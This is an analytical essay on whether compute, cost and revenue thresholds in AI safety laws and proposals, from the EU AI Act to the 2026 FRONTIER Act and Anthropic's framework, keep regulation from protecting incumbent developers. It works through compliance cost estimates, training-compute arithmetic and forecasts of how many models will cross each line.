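# Compute and cost thresholds as a reply to the charge that AI regulation protects incumbents

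## The regulatory moat critique and the reply that small developers can be exempted

A regulatory moat is a barrier to new competitors that arises because rules cost them more, relative to their size, than they cost established firms. Critics of safety legislation for advanced AI commonly object that rules aimed at the largest developers will protect them, because a company like OpenAI or Google can pay for a compliance department and a start-up cannot.

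Lawmakers have often answered this critique by imposing duties only above a threshold that small developers are unlikely to reach. The most familiar kind is a compute threshold, which is set at an amount of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. These are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The two best-known compute thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. Other laws use a cost threshold, set at the money spent on training a model, or a company-size threshold, set at the developer's revenue or research spending.

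### How a rule can favour the firms it burdens

The critique starts from the observation that many compliance costs are fixed. A developer needs a written safety policy, a lawyer who has read the statute and a procedure for reporting incidents whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. The larger developer does not need a thousand times as many of them.

In a hypothetical case, a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 25% of the budget for a start-up with $20 million a year and 0.05% for a company with $10 billion, so the start-up pays 500 times as much relative to its budget.

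An established firm may therefore support such a rule even though it has to pay too. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. In the example, the large company gains if the competition it avoids would have reduced its profits by more than $5 million a year, a small amount for a firm of that size. The effect depends on the cost being fixed. A rule that cost every developer 1% of its budget would give nobody this advantage. Real rules impose both fixed and variable costs. Drafting a policy costs about the same for every developer, while the cost of testing grows with the number of models a developer releases.

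The AI version of the charge dates to the licensing debate of 2023. On 16 May of that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon echoed the call. Less than a month after the hearing, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that "the ongoing lobbying for a licensing regime can be seen as regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would bend regulation to its own interests. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and thought those companies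 could then dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

The critique combines a claim about why large AI firms support regulation with a claim about whether regulation protects them, and each needs its own evidence. The firms' motives have not been constant. By May 2025 Altman and Smith were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders. But a rule can protect large firms whether or not they asked for it, so its effect matters more.

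### The reply as four premises

The reply dates from the same 2023 hearing as the licensing proposal, where Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define its scope. Altman answered that the law should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale, and that the easiest way to draw the line would be by compute. He said he would prefer a capability threshold, a line set by what a model can do in tests, though he thought it harder to define. Six days later OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that models below "a significant capability threshold" should be exempt from licences and audits. Legislators then took up the argument. When California considered SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed, a California State Assembly committee analysis called its requirements "not onerous", in part because they would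 apply only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

Set out in full, the reply needs four premises:

1. Compliance costs weigh mostly on small firms.
2. A line in compute or cost separates small developers from large ones.
3. The line keeps doing so as technology changes.
4. The rules above the line do not shield the firms already there.

If all four premises hold, a law with such a line creates no moat worth worrying about. Critics accept premise 1, since their own argument rests on it, and the exemption removes small firms from the law's reach. The dispute is mostly about the other premises. Kapoor and Narayanan had already considered a compute line in June 2023 and thought it would work for a few years at most, because training costs keep falling. They were concerned about enforcement, since there would eventually be too many capable developers to police. Falling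 costs also threaten the exemption, because small developers would in time cross a fixed line. Premise 4 concerns companies that the exemption does not help, such as a growing firm about to cross the line and compete with the leaders.

### What compliance with AI rules costs

Premise 1 is plausible, but there is less evidence for it in AI than the confidence of both sides suggests. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, assume that large firms bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups do. They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, so the assumption is at least common ground. They also cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, but an average does not show how that share varies with firm size.

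The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, helped write the study behind the European Commission's assessment of the draft AI Act. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimated that a new quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper set-up figure is 16.5% of yearly revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million, but about 0.003% for one that takes in €10 billion. CEPS stressed that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount. Large companies are more likely to have one already, so the gap may well be wider than these percentages suggest. But these duties apply to high-risk uses of AI, such as grading students, and don't depend on the 10^25 compute threshold.

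California's privacy rules on risk assessment are a second case. The state's economists estimated that each business would need 120 hours in the first year, which costs $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart (2025) objected in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that many small businesses would have to hire outside specialists. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the same work costs $17,760. If Rinehart is right, small firms pay more in total as well as relative to their size.

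The U.S. Department of Commerce has published the clearest official estimate of the burden of a rule with a compute threshold. Its proposed reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters, to notify the government every quarter and answer its questions about safety testing and security. The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year in total across all respondents. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small entities.

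Rinehart divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. Even if lawyers did all the work, at the hourly wage of about $100 that California's economists used, it would cost each company about $33,500. Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. They may be right, since Rinehart notes that a 2018 review by Congress's auditors found large errors in both directions in estimates of this kind. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for one company. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140, which is weak evidence of the true figure but does show how uncertain it is. Still, if the estimate were one hundred times too low, the yearly cost per company would be about $3.4 million, far less than the cost of the models these companies train. The estimate covers only reporting, so a law that also required new safety tests or outside audits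 would cost more.

Regulators may also pass their own costs on to the industry. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated would likely cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover that cost. A flat fee would burden the smallest covered company most, a problem that a fee based on revenue would avoid.

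These figures are all forecasts, not costs that developers recorded after a rule took effect. They support the general claim that some AI rules carry fixed costs, but they do not show how large those costs are for developers of advanced models. The costs may also fall. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work of running evaluations, compiling reports and monitoring for incidents, though they do not expect every cost to disappear. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI tools can largely automate compliance, partly to ease the worry about start-ups.

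### From model size to operations and dollars

Premise 2 is a claim about who can afford to train what, and a little arithmetic makes it concrete. For most language models, a standard approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.)

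Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and American thresholds. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, is this size.

Converting operations into a dollar cost requires two more assumptions. Suppose each chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Then 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours.

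| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | about $9 million | No | No |
| Run exactly at the EU line | 10^25 | about $14 million | At the line | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | about $53 million | Yes | No |
| Run exactly at the US line | 10^26 | about $140 million | Yes | At the line |

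Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate half as much, $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a rent of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from the higher computing speed their totals imply, about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Estimates of this kind are accurate to within about a factor of two.

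Both sets of figures also cover only the cost of renting chips for the final run, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the legal research organisation Institute for Law and AI, puts 10^26 operations at roughly five times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. At the prices above, GPT-4's final run would therefore cost about $28 million, yet Altman said that developing the model cost "much more" than $100 million. Older chips account for some of the difference, and spending outside the final run probably accounts for much of the rest.

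Even so, the thresholds seem too high for most small developers to reach. The start-up with the $20 million budget would have to spend 70% of it on one training run to reach the European threshold, and seven years' budget to reach the American one. Falcon, which Kapoor and Narayanan ranked in mid-2023 among the most capable open-source language models, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. If those chips had run at their peak speed the whole time, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, one sixteenth of the European threshold.

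### Why compute comes first

A legislature that only wanted to spare small firms could exempt them by revenue. Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI favour compute because it also gives some indication of what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused.

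The practical advantages of a compute threshold matter at least as much. Compute is a single number that a developer can work out from the model's design and the amount of training data. Because chips are expensive, developers plan large runs carefully, so they can know before training starts whether the law will apply and can secure the model while they train it. Outsiders can check the figure too, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and don't need to see the model. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. And because compute costs money, a high enough threshold exempts the small companies, academics and individual researchers who could least afford to comply.

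There is some disagreement about which compute to count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would otherwise have to re-measure it each time. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which could push a model near the threshold over it.

Capability tests track danger more closely than compute or cost thresholds do, but a developer can run them only after paying to train the model. The tests are also expensive, and there is no standard way to do them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand dangerous-capability tests of every new model, "a death knell for many startups". This is a good argument against universal testing, but it has less force against critics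 who want no new duties at all, or who would exempt firms by revenue.

Nobody in this group thinks compute measures risk well. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy", because the links from compute to prediction error, from error to capability and from capability to harm are all loose. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers reversed its goal. Specialised models like it may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

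Both works therefore recommend compute as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should decide most of the precautions. Heim and Koessler also argue that duties should be cheaper and less final when the measure that triggers them is cruder, and that stricter duties should have a higher threshold. By that standard, a small reporting duty at 10^26 operations is easy to defend against the moat critique, but a costly licence that depended on compute alone would not be.

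## Where the lines are drawn and whom they spare

Executive Order 14110 imposed only a reporting duty on developers above its threshold of 10^26 operations. They had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the learned parameters) and the results of their safety tests. The order was revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule, so the department's estimate that at most 15 companies would have to report was never tested.

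The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. That is the theoretical peak of about 100,000 H100 chips, far more than a small developer could buy. Another threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the main one. At the prices in the previous section, a training run of that size costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Premise 2, that the line separates small developers from large ones, was never true of this threshold, which was based on the models' suspected danger regardless of who trained them.

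### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides.

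The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. It may consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A small firm could therefore stay below the threshold and still face the stricter rules, but only if its model were unusually capable or popular.

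The 10^25 FLOP threshold exempts developers below it only from the heavier set of rules. If their models are general-purpose, they must generally still provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and many start-ups can reach that.

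Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $18 million of rented computing. A start-up that adapts the model to answer legal questions would use a tiny fraction of that.

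Neither the order nor the Act exempts a developer from these rules for lack of money. A company with 30 employees and one generous investor has the same duties as Google if it trains a model of the same size.

### Adding a second condition

American legislators have since moved to tests with two conditions. California's SB 1047 at first used only a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, critics expected this threshold to cover far more than the most advanced models as computing became cheaper, so a later amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Developers of models above both thresholds would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

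The amendment's initial effect depends on the price of computing. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, every model over the compute line was over the cost line too. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, the bill would have applied only to models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. Its second threshold is the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. Any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Only a developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must publish and follow a full safety framework. A start-up that trains a very large model is therefore exempt from most of the law.

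New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that relied on the cost of computing, but the final amendments replaced that with California's revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the result direct harmonisation with existing rules. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires an independent audit of large developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit, and that the three laws share their scope and definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these laws and similar bills in other states.

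The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July as H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to put a developer in the lowest tier. Each higher tier requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum amount of AI spending, added up over the previous 36 months. A discussion draft published in June had set a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

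The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties in each tier. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical incidents. Large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers must give a government-licensed verification organisation ongoing access to their records so it can judge whether their precautions are adequate.

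The dollar thresholds are lower than they look because they cover three years. The large tier starts at both $50 million in revenue, or less than $17 million a year on average, and $1 billion in AI spending, or about $333 million a year. Almost any company with a successful product would meet the revenue threshold, so the spending threshold mostly determines which companies are in the large tier.

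### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic, one of the companies these rules would cover, has proposed a lower compute threshold. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers of models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

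The proposal covers only developers that meet both the compute and financial criteria, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* correctly reports. Some press accounts have treated the criteria as alternatives, which would make the proposal much broader. It would then cover a university that trained one large model with donated computing, or a carmaker that spent $1 billion on driving software. Anthropic had already proposed a combination of tests in its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would also have exempted start-ups based on revenue or research spending.

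| Law or proposal | Training compute | Financial condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, or designation | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Model's compute cost over $100 million | Safety plan, reasonable care |
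| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315: large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year | Safety framework; audit in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act: large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
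| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion, a year | Published risk reports, outside evaluation, security |

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the ideas in the June framework. The draft therefore probably keeps some financial test, but it may not, since Cimino added that it left out some of what the company wanted.

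The figures in the draft that drew the most attention set how much harm justifies a court order, not which developers the bill covers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The scope test matters more because the draft would override state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The June framework has no lower tier. If the draft follows it, a developer with a very large model but modest revenue and spending would lose even the light duties it now has in California. The FRONTIER Act would override the same state laws but keep similar duties for such a developer.

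### When several firms build one model

The best-developed objection to these lines comes from two members of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that a model's high cost doesn't show that its developer is large, because small teams raise a lot of money to meet the cost of training. A $100 million line might therefore cover a start-up that has investors but few customers.

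Appenzeller and Perault also argue that it is often unclear whose costs to count. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a base model that cost another developer $40 million, the cost of the resulting model could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, raises the same problem. For one model that DeepSeek distilled onto Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, the research behind it millions, and all the related work at both companies close to $1 billion. If the law counted everything, start-ups that use cheap methods to compete could fall under rules meant for their largest rivals.

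The ambiguity is real, but the example does not show that it would bring many small firms under the law. Both $10 million and $50 million are well below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The bill also had a separate rule for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's full duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The fine-tuner in the example would not count as a new provider under the Commission's guidelines either, if both companies paid the same price for computing, because $10 million is a quarter of $40 million.

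Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in data, experiments and failed attempts. SB 1047 counted only the market price of the computing used in training, so salaries and abandoned projects would not have brought a start-up over the threshold. They would be a serious problem under a law that counted all development costs.

A vaguely worded compute threshold can raise the same problem. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 adapting a free model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. On one reading, the original run counts towards the start-up's total, so the start-up has trained a frontier model. On another, only its own computing counts. A sentence like the Commission's one-third rule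 would settle this. Even on the stricter reading, the start-up would be in the lowest tier, since it has neither the revenue nor the spending of a large developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that legislators would have to decide whether a count of compute includes failed runs, the computing used to generate synthetic data, and any learning a model does after release. States could decide differently, so the same model could be covered in California and exempt in New York. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote before the three states settled on common definitions. Those definitions make such conflicts less likely, although regulators can still interpret them differently.

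### Revenue or spending

Appenzeller and Perault would base the threshold on revenue instead. They argue that a company with substantial revenue has already succeeded in the market and can hire lawyers and auditors, so the law would leave start-ups free to develop models until they reach that point. Revenue is also easier to measure than the portion of several companies' costs that went into one model.

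Whether a threshold spares start-ups while still covering the leading developers depends on the amount. They reasonably reject a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would catch many start-ups. But they also suggest borrowing the $550 billion threshold from a competition bill aimed at the largest online platforms, and say that a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold would probably still separate small firms from large ones. When they wrote, a $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic and covered only conglomerates such as Google and Microsoft. A safety law that exempted two of the leading developers would protect start-ups but fail to achieve most of its purpose.

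Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to regulate companies instead of models, but for a different reason. They think many risks come from how a developer runs its business. For example, a company can fail to guard a valuable algorithm from spies or let a disloyal employee sabotage its security. Rules that apply only to particular models would not cover such failures. A compute threshold can also miss strong models from the leading companies. Their example is o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

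Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. This largely removes the problem of assigning costs, because each company counts only its own spending. In the fine-tuning example, one developer has spent $10 million and the other $40 million, and nobody has to decide how much of the second sum belongs to the first company's model. A threshold that high would also spare nearly every start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

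Spending seems a better measure than revenue of who needs protection. A laboratory with no product might spend $2 billion a year of its investors' money and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would not count as a large developer under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because all of them require revenue. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would both cover it. The laboratory could clearly afford to comply, since the $5 million rule imagined in the previous section would take 0.25% of its budget. A real company without a product to sell, Safe Superintelligence, raised about $3 billion in its first year after being founded in 2024.

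A spending threshold can miss a giant company that trains one very large model on a small part of its budget. A retailer with billions in revenue that spent $400 million on AI over three years would count as a large developer under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would miss it too, because the retailer's ordinary sales are not revenue from AI. To cover both a rich AI laboratory and this retailer, a law would have to accept either high total revenue or high AI spending as its financial condition.

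Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues that a standard built around the largest models still affects start-ups that build on those models, even if it does not apply to the start-ups themselves. This is plausible, since a developer may raise its prices to cover the cost of compliance, or delay a release. But the burden would fall on customers of every size, and it would protect the developer from competition mainly where the developer competes with its own customers.

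### Dangerous models from small companies

Every exemption based on company size leaves some risk uncovered, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Governor Newsom similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also warned that some powerful models might fall below the bill's compute threshold.

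DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a developer can do below these thresholds. The Chinese company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 was among the best freely available models when it came out in December 2024. Such a model falls outside any law that requires 10^26 operations, and adding a financial condition to that law can only exempt more developers.

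Regulating by company would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year, but not an equally capable model from a company that spends $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap because they think regulators have too little expertise to supervise everybody and new risks will appear first at the largest developers. That is a reasonable bet for risks that only the most advanced models pose, but a poor one for biological design tools, which can be cheap to train and for which no American law in the table now sets a lower threshold.

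The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate individual models. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A regulator could reduce that incentive by running the tests itself, but it would then have to test small developers' models too, and they would lose part of the exemption meant to protect them.

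## Whether a fixed line goes out of date, and how it could be updated

Premise 3 of the reply is that a line separating small developers from large ones will still separate them as technology changes. Two trends have opposite effects on a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper hardware lets small firms train models above it. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, so developers can build capable models below it. Critics often answer that technology makes any such line obsolete, but they tend to merge these two trends.

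### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

If the cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million today would cost about $23.5 million in five years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today by using about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

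The first of these rates is somewhat faster than current estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performs about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, so the $140 million run would still cost about $38 million after five years. A start-up that can spend $14 million on one run can reach the European threshold now, but at that rate it would have to wait almost nine years before the same money bought 10^26 operations.

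Appenzeller, the Andreessen Horowitz investor who prefers revenue thresholds, expects faster change. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation with Perault, he calls any fixed number "a time bomb" because AI chips became a thousand times faster in ten years. He says a hobbyist with one chip will eventually be able to cross the line. But speed per chip overstates the change for a developer on a budget, since newer chips cost more and part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. If computing per dollar grows 1.3 times a year, a dollar will buy only about 14 times as much after a decade. A single H100 would need roughly 790 years to perform 10^25 useful operations, and a chip a thousand times faster would still need more than nine months. Appenzeller is right that the line will become easier to cross, but a hobbyist with one chip is at least a decade from crossing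 it.

Algorithms seem to improve faster than hardware, though nobody knows the rate precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers the rate from models' test results, estimates about sixfold a year, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. At sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later.

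One pair of models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, fits the lower estimate. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 came out 21 months later, took about a sixth as many, and scored higher than the original GPT-4 on common tests.

These gains may not reach all developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that they depend heavily on the size of the training run. Most of the gain at 2023 levels of compute came from one change, replacing an older network design with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models are based on. In runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware. If that pattern holds, small developers benefit less from new methods than large ones do. But a run of 10^16 operations is a billion times smaller than one at the European threshold, so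 the finding is weak evidence about a start-up that trains with 10^24 operations.

### One number for two aims

A threshold meant to spare small firms should rise as hardware gets cheaper, but one meant to catch dangerous models should fall as algorithms improve. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 operations, and each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 and algorithms by a factor of three. After three years, the threshold would have to rise to about 2.2 × 10^26 to stay equally expensive to reach, but fall to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering equally capable models. The first figure is about 60 times the second, so one number cannot serve both aims for long.

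In spring 2024, Dean Ball described the dilemma in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. If regulators raise the line along with the frontier, they cover only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, much of the industry ends up under government oversight. Ball concluded that compute should trigger reporting duties at most. He and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating companies instead of models.

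Heim and Koessler agree that it is not obvious whether the line should move up or down. They would raise it if models above it turned out to pose little risk, or if it burdened many developers who have few resources. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society could withstand an attack. None of these can be inferred from a trend in computing, so it is hard to write a formula for the line in advance.

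### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

The two aims conflicted in the argument over Anthropic's proposals. On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He allowed that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but said that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of the post.

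Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the 10^25 FLOP line was about a hundredth of what leading models now take, which is roughly 10^27 FLOP. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his objection that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models".

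Anthropic is cautious about compute thresholds for nearly the opposite reason. It warns that dangerous models may come to need less compute. A threshold of 10^25 could be too low to address Sacks's concern about whom it burdens and, before long, too high to catch the models that worry Anthropic.

The cost of reaching the threshold matters more to a small firm than the distance from the frontier, and Sacks has a point here. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million now. If hardware kept improving at the current rate, it would cost less than $4 million in five years, which many start-ups could pay.

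But Anthropic's June framework also has a financial test, which the draft bill probably keeps. If it does, a start-up that trains a custom model for $14 million would remain exempt, as would most of Silicon Valley. If the bill relies on compute alone, Sacks's prediction is plausible.

Even with the test, some young companies would be covered. a16z mentions one with few employees that reached $500 million in annualised revenue about 15 months after it started. Such a company may have no compliance department yet, though it can afford one.

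### How many models are above the lines

The research group Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. By April 2025 there were two such models, and about 30 above 10^25. An undated Epoch AI count lists 33 models at or above 10^25. That is close to the April figure, so the count probably also dates from 2025, and the number is almost certainly much higher now.

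Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast these numbers to 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of it. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the median, with the range that contains 90% of the results in brackets.

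| Models covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, total by end of year | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row is a relative threshold, which moves with the frontier. Its count looks far more stable than the others partly because it includes only new models, while the counts for fixed thresholds also include models from earlier years. If only new models are counted for 2028, the medians imply about 48 above 10^25 and 15 above the relative threshold. That gap is still large, and it grows each year.

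Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which makes the check less convincing. Epoch AI's projection is somewhat higher, at about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they probably undercount models far behind the frontier.

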